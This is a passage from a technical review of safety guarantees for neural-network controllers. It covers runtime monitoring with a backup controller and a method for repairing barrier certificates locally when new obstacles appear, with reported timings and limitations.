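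Longer predictions produced more warnings. For the largest network, the monitor issued warnings in 5 of 323 runs when it predicted 4 seconds ahead and in 181 when it predicted 20 seconds ahead. Some of these may be false alarms, because the predicted region also contains states that the satellite would never have reached.

Without a warning, the guarantee covers only the next T seconds. After a warning, safety depends on the backup controller. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that this controller may act too late if the system is already close to the edge of the invariant set.

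### Repairing a certificate for a new obstacle

A valid certificate can become useless when the surroundings change, for instance when rocks fall onto a road in a mine. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the old certificate and policy everywhere except in a box around the new obstacle.

Inside the box, the method first tries to reuse all but the last layer of the old network. The network's output is B = w·φ(x), where φ(x) is the output of the second-to-last layer and w contains the weights of the last one. If φ stays fixed, all the conditions are linear in w, just as the conditions on a polynomial certificate are linear in its coefficients, so linear programming can find w quickly. The linear program enforces the conditions on a grid, with Lipschitz margins to cover the states between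 grid points. If no suitable w exists, the method also adjusts the policy inside the box, and if that fails too, it trains a new policy and certificate there.

The system must also stay safe when it enters or leaves the box. Lv and colleagues calculate the states where it can cross and bound both certificates there to prove that the combined function cannot become positive at a crossing.

They tested the method on four small control problems, adding obstacles one at a time, up to five. The table gives the time for the first and third obstacles.

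| Problem | Full retraining, first obstacle | Repair, first obstacle | Repair, third obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 1,516 s | 68 s | 14 s |
| B2 | 1,310 s | 50 s | 11 s |
| Mountain car | 1,114 s | 322 s | 29 s |
| Pendulum | Failed | 932 s | 86 s |

Lv and colleagues report that repair was on average 17.3 times faster than full retraining, but this average covers only the three cases in which retraining succeeded, with speed-ups of about 22, 26 and 3.5. From the second obstacle on, retraining never succeeded within its two-hour limit. Later repairs were usually faster because they could start from an earlier repaired certificate. After five obstacles, the repaired policies earned on average 16.2% less reward than the originals.

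The size of the box affects the result. For the mountain car's third obstacle, a box at 60% of the default scale left too little room for any repair. At 140%, the method had to train a new policy and certificate, which took about 400 seconds instead of 12.

A successful repair restores the guarantee for all future time, provided the model and the Lipschitz constants are correct and the sensors have located the obstacle accurately. No certificate covers the new obstacle until the repair is finished. The first repair for the pendulum took more than 15 minutes, so a real machine would need a safe place to wait.
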